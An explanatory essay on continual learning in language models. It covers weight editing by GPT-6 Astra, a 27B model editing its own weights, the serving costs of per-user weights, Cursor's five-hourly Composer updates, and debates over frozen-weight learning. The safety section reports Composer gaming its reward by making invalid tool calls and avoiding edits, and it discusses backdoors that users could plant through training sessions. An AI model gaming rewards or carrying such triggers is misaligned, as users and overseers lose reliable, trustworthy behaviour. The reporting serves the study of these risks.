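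Astra edited two layers, changing 131,072 of about 800 million weights (0.016%), and the MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The successful session took about 20 hours, according to Inc. Russia.

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, had Astra edit the same model for mathematics three more times, with up to 50 test requests per attempt. The score rose by 29, 5 and 27 percentage points. The best edit changed only 1,023 weights, while the worst changed more than a million. The effect is real, but a single attempt may produce only a small gain.

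### A model that edits itself

Astra is thousands of times larger than the model it repaired. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan and colleagues instead had Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, edit its own weights.

At the start of a session, the model receives its own graded answers to 256 practice math problems. It can then read and replace its weights in Python, running code up to 200 times. The software switches gradients off and refuses any code that would train or run the network. To see what an edit does, the model has to use one of its 20 "forward passes", each of which, despite the name, can cover up to 128 complete answers. It can also use one to read its hidden states on texts it chooses.

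Most of the evidence comes from paired tests, in which the original and edited weights answer the same problems with the same random seeds. If $d_i$ is the change in the share of correct answers on problem $i$, a test on $m$ problems reports the average change and its standard error:

$$\hat\delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i d_i, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_i (d_i - \hat\delta)^2}$$

Suppose the scores on four problems change by 0.5, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The average gain is 12.5 points, but the standard error is about 24 points, so the test provides almost no evidence of a real improvement. A model with only 20 requests has to plan them carefully.

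After the model chooses an edit, the software tests it on 256 reserved problems that the model can't access. The model then submits or withdraws the edit. Fan and colleagues evaluated the submitted edits on 490 further problems, with eight answers to each. The original model scored 57.2%.

| Session | Edit | Change on reserved problems (points) | Decision | Score on 490 new problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
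| 1 | Raised a bias by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 ± 1.2 | Submitted | 57.8 |
| 2 | Subtracted a measured direction in layer 63 | +6.6 ± 1.5 | Submitted | 61.3 |
| 3, 4, 7 | None kept | – | Withdrew | – |
| 5, 6 | Changed how fast some layers forget | +0.2 ± 1.2 | Withdrew | – |
| 8 | Raised the same bias by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 ± 1.2 | Submitted | 63.8 |

Two of the eight sessions produced a statistically significant improvement. On the reserved test, the best edit scored the same as the nearly useless one from session 1, perhaps because that test allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer, while the final evaluation allowed 16,384.

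The best edit simply adds the same number to one bias setting in all of Qwen3.5's Gated DeltaNet layers, the fast-weight layers with a forgetting gate. According to the explanation the model generated, this makes the layers forget faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. Faster forgetting could also make the model worse at recalling details from long documents, but Fan and colleagues tested this edit only on mathematics.

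They also write that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions. But the edits don't build on one another, because every session starts from the original weights and each submitted edit replaces the previous one. The sessions differ only in their random seeds, so their order is arbitrary. If session 1 had come last, its edit would have replaced a model scoring 63.8% with one scoring 57.8%. Only one of the six possible orders of the three submitted edits gives a steady rise.

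The evidence that edits can build on each other is slightly better when a stronger model makes them. In *Keel* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), Astra edited small Qwen models that loop on questions about images. A second round of edits changed just six numbers in an already repaired model and improved it further.

### Finishing more answers or giving better ones

The MIT gain came mostly from the small model finishing more of its answers. Before the edit, about 7% of its answers ended within the limit and 7.9% were correct, so nearly everything it finished must have been right. Afterwards, about 67% ended within the limit and 48.1% were correct, so at most about 72% of the finished answers were right, if cut-off answers rarely count as correct. Astra also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, but achieved no significant gain. Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra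 had no single local cause to remove.

The same calculation is even clearer for the 27B model. Originally, 33.6% of its answers ran out of tokens. The other 66.4% included essentially all the correct ones, so about 86% of finished answers were right. That share was still about 86% with the edits from sessions 2 and 8, and the session 8 edit raised the proportion of answers that finished to 73.9%. More finished answers can therefore account for the whole gain, without any improvement in the mathematics.

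Only 5.6% of the original 27B model's answers ended in a loop, but the best edit reduced unfinished answers by 7.5 percentage points. At least some of the answers it helped the model finish must therefore have been long without being repetitive. Learning to reach a conclusion sooner is useful, although a higher token limit might have let the model finish some of the same answers.

Hu and colleagues' results on other subjects also suggest that the edits repair a general fault. Their best mathematics edit raised the small model's score on SciBench, a set of university science problems, by 20 points, while an edit made for SciBench raised it by 17. On two tests that rely more on knowledge, MedXpertQA for medicine and MMLU-Pro for general subjects, the best candidate edits gained less than a point and Astra discarded them. Astra's edits to a model with 9 billion weights, which already scored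 97.7% on MATH-500, changed its scores on seven benchmarks by −1.1 to +3.0 points.

Budget forcing is a much simpler fix that gives most of the same benefit. It cuts off the reasoning shortly before the token limit and prompts the model for its answer. The table shows average accuracy on the six image benchmarks in *Keel*.

| Model | Original (%) | Budget forcing (%) | Best result with editing (%) |
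|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.2 | 53.5 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 65.2 | 71.3 | 72.3 |

Editing added only one point to the 2B model's result, which also relies on budget forcing. The 0.8B model's result builds on the MIT edit, which alone gave 55.0%. Edited models also write shorter answers, which saves computation with every use.

The best evidence that editing can add a skill comes from *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026). The editor receives a model's weights and sixteen examples of a task, and can run the model at most fifty times. It tries to write into the weights what the model would otherwise learn from examples in its prompt. In an office, for example, it might use sixteen correctly filed invoices to edit a model so that it files later invoices correctly without seeing examples. The comparison with fine-tuning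 covers six tasks, and one editor did worse than fine-tuning when unfinished runs are counted. Adding a skill goes beyond fixing loops, but a model that can do a task from examples already has much of the necessary skill before the edit.

### Repairing a damaged copy

Fan and colleagues also gave the 27B model a copy of itself in which they had overwritten eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with strong random noise. They told the model only that some values were corrupt. The damaged copy answered none of 200 test problems correctly, while the original scored 58.5%.

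The model compared the largest weight in each matrix with the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most about 162 in every other matrix. The model then capped extreme values in the damaged matrix and in 19 others it suspected, which raised the copy's score to 33.0%. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, the score was 55.0%, so the model had found the fault but lost some of the gain by changing undamaged matrices. Capping all 20 matrices also raised accuracy on image questions from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the original, although the model had tested the repair only on text.

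This is good debugging, but the fault was easy to find. In an earlier check, noise less than a third as strong had barely affected accuracy, so the researchers needed very large values to break the model. A simple search for outliers can find such values. The repair also didn't recover any lost information. The new values in the damaged rows were unrelated to the original ones, and capping them only made the noise mostly harmless. The undamaged model did all the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that a broken model could fix itself.

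Smaller models from the same family failed at both tasks. When the 2B model worked on its own weights, nine in ten of its code runs failed, and it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4B model added random noise and kept adding edits through 17 paired tests in which its edited version solved nothing, then withdrew them. The 9B model submitted its noisy edit, and its score fell from 47.5% to zero.

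Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. This is plausible, since only the 27B model measured its hidden states carefully and acted on its test results. But each smaller model had only one complete session per task. The 27B model also withdrew its edit to its own weights under the token limit that all four sizes shared. It succeeded only in later sessions that the smaller models didn't get, where shorter answers allowed more tests.

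### Understanding or search

An editor could find a good change by understanding the network or by trying many changes and keeping one that works. *Keel* reports some evidence that its editors understood the network. Independent editors starting from the original weights traced the loops to the attention outputs of the middle layers. In the smaller model, stronger removal of the directions they found stopped more loops, and amplifying those directions caused more loops. We would expect these effects if the editors had found part of the real mechanism.

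But different editors also found quite different fixes. In the same 24-layer model, the MIT edit changed layers 15 and 19, while all three of Hu and colleagues' mathematics edits changed the last layer. The 27B model began by editing its own late layers, where finished and unfinished answers differed most, but testing showed that most of these edits made it worse. It then guessed that the cause might lie earlier and edited layer 8, which was its first success and raised its score from 57.2% to 58.3%.

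Astra's need for a clear signal supports the same conclusion. In *Keel*, it mostly submitted no edit when the researchers gave it no diagnosis and asked only for higher accuracy. A gain of a few points is hard to distinguish from noise with so few tests, whereas a drop in looping is obvious.

Reading weights without running the network is harder still. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as plain text, with no tools. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of photographs, Claude correctly separated the outputs for vehicles from those for animals. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs, Claude still found the two groups, but it misinterpreted every pair of classes it tried to interpret because it relied on the dataset's usual order. It also mistook a highly accurate classifier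 of satellite images for one trained on animal photographs. These were mostly single runs, and Ahmed didn't test editing or Astra, but they show how a model's memory of familiar datasets can be mistaken for an understanding of the weights.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested a wider range of abilities with 42 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 overall. Leading models could read small networks and write working control policies directly as weights, but they could not yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. The failure to patch language models fits the other results if the successful repairs depended heavily on an obvious symptom and repeated testing.

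### "A limit of our tools"

Fan and colleagues call the separation of training and inference "a limit of our tools, not a property of intelligence". They argue that developers kept the two apart because training needs gradients and a separate pipeline, while self-editing needs only the equipment that already runs the model. The sessions that produced their largest gains each took a few hours on one GPU. The edits add no computation to later answers, and a person can read their code and undo them.

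A weight change doesn't require a gradient, but gradients were not the main obstacle to merging reasoning with learning, since TTT-E2E and TTT-Discover already compute them during use. The self-editing session is also a separate phase. The model does no work for a user while it experiments, and it reasons with its original weights throughout. The results of one test can influence the next only through the model's context and notes. The model therefore uses in-context learning to find a persistent weight update.

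Fan and colleagues' conclusion, which is closer to what they demonstrated, describes a model that rewrites itself "between tasks", with checks that are easy to run, a way to reverse bad edits and a person to approve each new version. Their model had 3,000 practice problems with known answers for those checks. Most office work has no such answers, and writing the weight change without a gradient doesn't provide them.

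## What it would take to deploy models that keep learning

Fan and colleagues' self-editing model ran on its own GPU and served no users. A company with millions of users would have to decide which users' weights each update should change. Today, a model's users normally share one set of weights, and much of the low price of AI depends on that sharing.

### Why users share one set of weights

To generate a token, a chip has to move the model's weights from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Moving a weight takes much longer than using it once, so the software serves many conversations in a batch. It reads each weight once and applies it to the next token of every conversation that needs it.

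DeepSeek-V3 is a useful example because DeepSeek published its design. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. But different tokens use different experts, so the chips have to read nearly all the weights to process a large batch.

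Each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. For a batch of $B$ conversations, the arithmetic therefore takes $2BN_a/F$ seconds, where $N_a$ is the number of active weights and $F$ is the number of operations the chip can do per second. Reading the weights takes $bN/M$ seconds, where $N$ is the total number of weights, $b$ is the number of bytes per weight and $M$ is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second. The two times are equal when

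$$B = \frac{F\,b\,N}{2\,M\,N_a}$$

In a smaller batch, the arithmetic circuits spend part of their time waiting for weights.

DeepSeek served the model on Nvidia's H800 chips. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the H800 at 1,979 trillion operations per second with one-byte numbers and 3,352 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. Half the ratio of these speeds is about 295, and multiplying that by 671/37 (about 18.1) gives a batch of about 5,350 conversations. The model needs many chips, but adding chips increases both speeds equally, so the batch size stays the same.

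In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel puts the best batch size for this model at more than 2,400. The figure comes from his podcast interview with Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX. Pope uses the same method and almost the same hardware ratio, 300, but multiplies it by 8 because he assumes that 32 of the 256 experts are active. The model actually uses 8 of the 256 for each token, plus one expert that every token shares. Pope's 300 would give about 5,400 with the model's real ratio of total to active weights, so "more than 2,400" is true, but the correct figure is over twice as high.

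Real deployments can use larger batches. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (LMSYS, 2025) lists a DeepSeek test with 128 conversations per chip on 16 machines. With eight chips per machine, that is about 16,000 conversations, or three times the calculated batch. Pope says operators often double or triple the calculated size because real hardware falls short of its theoretical speed.

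The model is nearly two years old. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) reports that the model's successor, V4, stores its experts in half-byte numbers. This halves the time needed to read them, but chips that can also calculate with half-byte numbers do so faster, so batch size changes little. Pope says the hardware ratio has stayed fairly stable over several generations of chips.

### The cost of a private copy

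Weights that are unique to one user can't be used for anyone else's conversations. Mazurek and Schreiber (2025), in *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model*, estimate how many of the 256 experts in a layer are needed for a batch of $B$ conversations. If all experts are equally likely to be used, the number is $256\,(1-(31/32)^B)$, which is 8 for one conversation and about 252 for 128. The table uses this formula to compare costs on H800 chips, leaving out stored contexts and communication between chips.

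| Conversations sharing the weights | Weights read per step (GB) | Cost per token, relative to 5,350 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 295 |
| 16 | 278 | 140 |
| 128 | 660 | 41 |
| 535 | 671 | 10 |
| 5,350 | 671 | 1 |

Patel suggests that a single user might face a penalty of 100-fold or more, and this calculation supports that estimate. The penalty is 295-fold instead of 5,350-fold because one token needs only the active weights. The penalty also varies with the chip. The H20 has slightly more bandwidth than the H800 but much less computing power, so its balanced batch is about 670 and its single-user penalty is about 37-fold. On 16 H20s, Zhang and colleagues measured 43 tokens per second per chip with one conversation on each chip and 675 with 32, a 16-fold difference.

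A private copy is still possible. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model can run on a server costing about $10,000, at nearly 20 tokens per second. That is about 1.7 million tokens a day if the server runs nonstop. The same number of tokens would cost about 35 cents on LMSYS's large deployment, at its estimate of 20 cents per million.

A firm could instead rent 16 H800s, enough to hold the weights and some conversations. At $2 per chip per hour, the round figure Pope uses, this would cost about $280,000 a year. A bank could easily afford that, and its employees and AI agents might keep the chips busy. A ten-person accounting firm could not afford the chips or keep them busy. So Patel is right that private weights favour large organisations, but a firm can afford its own copy without running thousands of simultaneous conversations.

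### Contexts, adapters and full copies

Patel's argument applies if teaching a model a company's knowledge requires changing the full weights. With a stored context or a LoRA adapter, users can still share the base model.

Zhao and colleagues give a cache size of 70 kilobytes per token for a stored context, so a history of 100,000 tokens takes about 7 gigabytes. It would take about 52 gigabytes in Llama-3.1 405B, which compresses its cache less. The provider could keep only the text, which is well under a megabyte, but the model would then have to process it again in each session.

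An adapter's size depends on which matrices it changes. For a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, an adapter of rank $r$ stores $r(m+n)$ numbers instead of $mn$. One large attention matrix in DeepSeek-V3 measures 7,168 by 16,384, so a rank-16 adapter stores about 377,000 numbers instead of 117 million. Rank-16 adapters for all the attention matrices take about 0.2 gigabytes at two bytes per number, based on the dimensions that Mazurek and Schreiber list. Adapting every expert too would add about 13 gigabytes.

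| Method | Size per user | What users can share in a batch | Daily versions kept for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored context of 100,000 tokens | 7 GB as a cache | All the weights | Under 1 GB as text |
| LoRA adapter, attention only | 0.2 GB | The base model's weights | 77 GB |
| Full copy of the weights | 671 GB | Nothing | 245,000 GB |

The small adapter takes up as much memory as about 3,000 tokens of stored context, so personalising this model with it takes little memory. But the chips have to process each user's adapter separately. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that the usual batched multiplication covers the base weights but can't include different adapters for different users. If all 5,350 conversations used different adapters, the chips would have to read 1.1 terabytes of adapters for every token, which is more than the size of the base model.

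Special software makes this manageable. *S-LoRA* (2023) runs the base model for everyone in one batch and handles the adapters with separate code. It keeps all the adapters in the computer's main memory and copies only the ones it needs to the GPU. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes how these adapters compete with the base weights and the stored contexts for GPU memory. The software also can't predict how long each answer will occupy that memory. Some adapters are much more popular than others, and they differ in size. The scheduler in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) accounts for both differences and needed up to 50% fewer GPUs.

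*MTA* (2025) describes one adapter per user as impractical at large scale. Its method keeps a bank of adapters from a limited number of users and blends the two most relevant ones into a starting point for each new user. This should work well for habits that many people share, such as a preference for short emails, but less well for a filing rule that only one firm follows.

### Training for each user

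Besides serving an adapter, someone also has to train it. The backward pass, which calculates the gradient, takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, which produces a prediction, so training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading it. Zhao and colleagues give a figure of about 250 billion operations per token for training DeepSeek-V3.

Epoch AI estimates that an office worker's day comes to roughly 100,000 tokens. Training on them once would take an H800 chip about 13 seconds at full speed. Varied examples helped O'Neill and colleagues' model retain facts. If the system similarly rewrote each passage in 24 ways before training, and the chip ran at a third of its top speed, training would take about 15 minutes. The chip time would cost about 50 cents per worker per day, not counting the rewriting. An employer might gladly pay this, but a company offering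 a free chatbot could hardly afford it for millions of users.

Memory is a bigger obstacle for full copies. For each weight, DeepSeek's training kept a one-byte working copy, a precise four-byte copy, a four-byte gradient and two running averages of two bytes each. For 671 billion weights, this adds up to 8.7 terabytes, which would fill 110 H800s before they stored any of the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. The small adapter would need only about 1.3 gigabytes for the same purposes because the base model stays frozen, but the chips would still have to hold the base model and run the backward pass through it.

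Updating a model's weights also makes other stored material out of date. A cache contains keys and values computed with the old weights, so the system has to recompute it when the weights change. When the provider releases a new base model, it has to retrain every adapter, since each was fitted to the old weights. With new versions coming out every few weeks, as with Google's Flash models, a firm would need to keep its original documents and corrections for retraining.

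### A shared model that changes every five hours

Pooled updates avoid most of these problems, because everyone still uses the same weights. The coding company Cursor already updates its Composer model this way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that can produce a new version every five hours.

Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version of its model and turns their reactions into rewards, based on signals such as whether they keep the code the model wrote. It then adjusts all the model's weights, runs tests to check that the new version isn't noticeably worse, and releases it. The short cycle keeps the training on-policy, or nearly so, because the rewards apply to answers from the version that Cursor is about to update.

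A comparison on live users showed modest gains. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor had earlier used the method on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and that, according to Cursor, handles over 400 million requests a day. The updated Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

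This is the clearest case so far of a commercial model learning from its use. The weights stay fixed between versions, so Composer doesn't learn from a correction while it is still working on the task. But the programmer who made the correction, and everyone else, could see the benefit the same day. The method suits coding unusually well because users quickly show whether they accept an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks. They are also exploring versions for particular organisations, which would bring back the cost of serving separate weights.

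### Lock-in and earlier releases

Patel expects models that learn from use to change how AI companies compete. Today, a programmer can start a project with one company's model and finish it with another's. If a model had spent months learning how a firm works, switching would be like replacing an experienced employee, and the provider could charge more.

The strength of this lock-in depends on where the knowledge is stored. A firm can give its notes and documents to any model, but an adapter works only with the base model it was trained for. A firm that keeps its records could train a replacement adapter, though this would take time and money. It would lose more if the provider held the only record of its employees' corrections.

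Companies would also have a reason to release their best models sooner. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February and released it to the public in June. If models learned mainly from use, Anthropic would have lost four months of learning by waiting, and a competitor with a slightly worse model could have caught up in that time. The company with the most users doing difficult work would also get the most useful feedback, which could let the leader improve faster than its rivals.

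Cursor's results show that this kind of feedback is valuable, but not that it would create a lasting lead. Much of the data from millions of users is probably repetitive, and a rival might need only a fraction of it. Companies could still feel strong pressure to release early, because they would have to decide before they knew how valuable the feedback was.

### Limits on using customers' data

Patel predicts that AI companies will offer discounts to customers who let the model train on their sessions, and may withhold their best models from those who don't. The sessions most useful for training often contain the most sensitive information. A law firm's corrections to a junior lawyer's draft could teach a model a lot, but they may also contain a client's secrets.

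If a company trains shared weights on one customer's confidential material, another customer could extract it. Removing names would help, but the facts of an unusual case can identify a client without them. The company could restrict training to simple signals, such as whether a user accepted an answer, but the answer itself may contain confidential details.

Deletion is another problem, because people in the European Union can in many cases require a company to erase their personal data. A company can delete one customer's adapter, but to reliably remove what one customer taught a pooled model, it would have to return to a version from before it used the data and repeat all the later training without it. If the model had been updated every five hours for three months, that would mean repeating more than 400 updates. Rules on consent and deletion may therefore push companies towards private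 adapters, even though a shared model is cheaper to serve.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

A safety test before release covers only the version tested. If the weights change afterwards, a later version could give dangerous help that the tested one refused. On Cursor's fastest schedule, a new version every five hours, quarterly tests would cover about one version in 430. Cursor tests each version before releasing it, but those tests mainly need to catch losses in coding performance. A thorough search for dangerous abilities could take much longer than five hours.

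Composer has already learned unwanted behaviour from its updates. Cursor discarded training examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such cheating is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation. This is plausible when the cheating annoys users, but they might be happy with flattery or insecure code for a long time.

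Some users could also teach the model harmful behaviour on purpose. Patel raises the possibility of a backdoor, which makes a model behave badly only in response to a particular trigger. An ordinary test would probably miss it because the tester wouldn't know the trigger. One person's sessions have little influence on an update based on billions of tokens, but an attacker could use many accounts. A private adapter confines the damage to one customer but doesn't prevent it. For example, an office assistant that learns from incoming email might learn a false bank account number from a fraudulent invoice.

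Safety training may not last through many updates. Safety behaviour depends on the same weights as everything else, and studies of fine-tuning have found that new training can weaken it even when the new examples are harmless. Mixing safety examples into the new data can reduce this effect. But most of this research covers one round of training, while a deployed model that keeps learning might go through thousands. Patel says he knows of little research on keeping a model safe through constant updates, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* warns that much technical alignment work assumes frozen weights.

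As a safeguard, a person could approve every new version, as Fan and colleagues recommend for models that edit themselves. This could work for a shared model with five versions a day. A company with a million private adapters would have to rely instead on automatic tests, limits on how far an adapter can change the model, and spot checks.

### Whether to write the rules now

Patel concludes that governments shouldn't lock in AI safety rules yet. Many proposals assume that a company finishes training, tests the model and then releases it. If the model changes every day, such rules would focus on a release that no longer matters much, and they might be hard to replace. Patel thinks monthly or quarterly risk inspections would make more sense, if governments want to evaluate AI companies at all.

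In a 2026 opinion column in Mint, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal argues that the same problem calls for new rules. Regulators often use a model's size or training compute to decide how closely to examine it, and a small model that kept learning could become dangerous without crossing those thresholds. The column cites SEAL's puzzle results as evidence of how quickly small models could improve. Eight hand-picked puzzles are weak evidence for that, but the objection to fixed thresholds doesn't depend on them, because a test at release can't measure what a model learns later.

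The column proposes requiring developers to build safety measures that survive later learning. Once they have done so, the organisation using the model would be liable for any harm, however careful it had been (strict liability). The column compares this to electricity, where the supplier's responsibility ends at the meter and the household is responsible for its own wiring.

The comparison fits a hospital that trains a private adapter on its own records, because the hospital chooses what the model learns. It doesn't fit a pooled model well, because the hospital can't see or control what thousands of other customers have taught the model, and the provider decides which updates to release. It would make more sense to hold the provider responsible for every version of a pooled model.

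Patel's case against locking in rules is strongest when the rules set detailed requirements for a single test before release. It is weaker against a rule that requires new tests whenever a model changes substantially, because that rule would work for both frozen and changing models. Regulators would still have to define a substantial change. The number of changed weights would be a poor measure, since GPT-6 Astra greatly raised a small model's mathematics score by editing only 0.016% of its weights. It would be better to measure changes in what the model can do and what it refuses to do, which itself requires frequent testing.

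## Whether learning on the job requires changing the weights

A company could avoid much of the expense of private adapters, frequent retraining and repeated safety tests if a model with frozen weights learned each job well enough. Researchers disagree about whether it can, partly because they mean different things by "learning". The word can describe an assistant that keeps a firm's filing rule and looks it up when needed, or a mathematician who works on a problem for ten years and may end up with concepts that nobody had at the start. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reserves "real" continual learning for building new knowledge, as the mathematician does, and doubts that a frozen network can do it.

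### Imitating a learner

Byrnes's main example uses Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A deep Q-network, which learns by trial and error to estimate how much reward each move will bring, starts with random weights and improves over a million steps. A transformer is trained to predict the Q-network's moves over those steps, much as a language model is trained to predict text. The transformer's weights are then frozen, and it takes over the game. Over another ten million moves, the Q-network would have kept updating its weights and might have found strategies it had never tried. Byrnes predicts that the transformer would not find them, even if it played as many moves and had them all in its context window.

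The argument assumes that open-ended learning is serial. For example, a player has to discover a trick shot before refining it. A frozen transformer must reproduce the effect of this whole history in its intermediate results, and its number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can take before producing a token. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, one attention layer performs one gradient step. At that rate, a network with 100 layers could imitate about 100 updates, while the Q-network makes millions. Byrnes also assumes that the only practical way to find out what a learning algorithm will know after millions of steps is to run them.

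The premise about serial steps seems right for invention but matters less for ordinary work. Byrnes himself says that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do an eight-hour programming task without learning anything new, by combining familiar ideas. Much office work is probably like this too.

The assumption about shortcuts is plausible but not certain. AlphaZero's network learned to predict in one pass what hundreds of simulations would find, but it had trained on the results of that search in a huge number of similar positions. Nobody can supply examples of where learning leads in a field that doesn't exist yet.

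The conclusion doesn't rule out language models that change their weights by gradient descent during use, as TTT-E2E does, because those models run a learning algorithm instead of imitating one.

### A transformer that watched other programs learn

DeepMind researchers had already tried something close to Byrnes's thought experiment. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, recorded reinforcement learning programs as they improved at many separate tasks. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the record so far, by minimising

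$$-\sum_t \log P_w(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $o_t$ is what the program observes, and $h_{t-1}$ is the history of earlier observations, actions and rewards. The programs get better over the course of each record. A transformer that sees several attempts can therefore reduce its loss by predicting slightly better play than it has just seen.

In one task, Dark Room, an agent has 20 steps to find an invisible goal on a 9-by-9 grid, and the goal stays in the same place from one attempt to the next. With its weights frozen, the transformer learned to find new goals over repeated attempts. It also learned a version with a hidden key and a hidden door, even though fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible layouts had appeared in training. A transformer trained only on expert play mostly failed to improve. The distilled transformer needed less experience than the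 programs it had imitated, though those programs reached slightly higher final scores.

These tasks are too simple to refute Byrnes. The transformer can wander until it finds the goal, and in later attempts it only has to return to where it last got a reward. It also needed only two to four attempts in its context to do nearly as well as possible, so it wasn't building on a long history.

A test with ten slot machines is better evidence that the transformer learned a method. In training, the odd-numbered machines usually paid out, while in the test the even-numbered ones did. The transformer learned which machines to play almost as well as the algorithm it had imitated, so it had not just memorised which machines paid out in training. But choosing among ten machines hardly requires building on earlier discoveries.

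Byrnes objects that researchers doing this kind of work confuse learning a task from a teacher with learning how to learn. If you watch a friend beat a video-game boss after 20 tries and then beat it yourself in two, you have mainly learned about the boss. Researchers could separate the two by cutting off the records well before the teacher masters the task, then checking whether the transformer surpasses the best play it saw. Laskin and colleagues trained their source programs until the programs stopped improving, so their main results don't test this.

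### Notes about unfamiliar ideas

A language model can take many more serial steps than it has layers, because each token it produces is fed back in at the first layer. A 100-layer model that produces 10,000 tokens can take up to a million dependent steps. It can also write notes to use later, such as where to look first when a certain bug appears.

Byrnes replies with another thought experiment, in which a developer removes all material related to linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from a model's training data, then puts several textbooks on it in the context window. A student might take weeks to understand matrix multiplication and only then make sense of eigenvectors, and her brain would change as she read, while the model's weights would stay the same. Any notes the model wrote would only add to the text it can't follow, so Byrnes predicts that it would fail on hard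 questions that go beyond the books. He argues similarly that external memory preserves information but doesn't supply the understanding needed to use it.

This argument may underestimate what good notes can do. Reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations it can easily use later. The model also doesn't have to process the textbook again for every token, because the cache stores intermediate results from each layer. When the model processes later tokens, though, only layers above layer 60 can use a result from layer 60. A looped design, which GPT-6 Astra reportedly has, gives a model more serial steps per token and so weakens Byrnes's premise.

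A more theoretical reply treats in-context learning as approximate Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each possible explanation and updates it with evidence:

$$P(h \mid D) \propto P(D \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here $h$ is an explanation and $D$ is the material in the context. Some researchers conjecture that gradient descent approximates the same process, in which case a long enough context might teach a model whatever training could. Byrnes answers that inference can choose only among explanations the model can represent. If $P(h)$ is zero, no evidence will raise it. Suppose a firm files invoices by due date, but its assistant can consider only payment date or receipt date. After a thousand invoices, the assistant would settle on whichever rule fits better and still misfile many of them. A real model can easily consider due dates, but nobody knows whether it could form an idea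 as unfamiliar to it as matrices are to the model in Byrnes's example.

An experiment with older models gives Byrnes some support. In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025), Han, Pari and colleagues asked models to write very simple programs in two deliberately strange programming languages, with the full rules and examples in the prompt. In one language, OpenAI's o1 printed two-letter words 65.5% of the time but sorted five items only 1% of the time. In the other, it printed words 93% of the time after ten examples but never computed a factorial.

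These are 2024 models, and o1, which had much more reinforcement learning than the others, did far better in the first language. Other results also suggest that models can learn more than isolated facts from context. In the *Nested Learning* experiments, models learned to translate Kalamang, an unfamiliar language, from material in the context, although they already had grammatical concepts such as the verb.

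Byrnes also pointed to reports from mathematicians that language models had not produced useful new concepts. Later in 2026, models that were probably frozen solved hundreds of open problems, so original research doesn't always require weight updates. But even an ingenious proof may only combine existing concepts, so these results weaken Byrnes's case but don't settle whether a frozen model could build a new field over many years.

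### Patel's saxophone students

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel argues that users can keep rewriting a language model's prompt, but the model never improves with practice at an ordinary job as an employee would. He compares this to a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after the first mistake and gives written notes to the next, who has never played either. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however much the teacher improved the notes.

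The example shows that some skills are hard to put into words. But a language model starting a new session is closer to a skilled player who has forgotten one particular band than to a beginner, and someone could write down much of what that player needs to know about the band.

Patel's own experience also supports this. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad until he had rewritten several paragraphs. The model had learned his style in context, but the product didn't keep what it had learned when the session ended. In another case, Claude Code undid an optimisation because its summary of the session left out the reason for it. Both cases are evidence that short sessions and poor summaries cause problems. Keeping the rewritten paragraphs might have preserved the model's understanding of Patel's style without changing the weights.

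The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to the essay, disputed Patel's claim that reinforcement learning is unlike human practice. People notice when something went well or badly and adjust, and a model could do the same using feedback from colleagues and its own judgement. Current models judge their work less reliably than people do and learn less from each experience, but Greenblatt considers these differences of degree. If he is right, learning on the job could come from improving existing training methods.

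### Skills that are hard to rehearse

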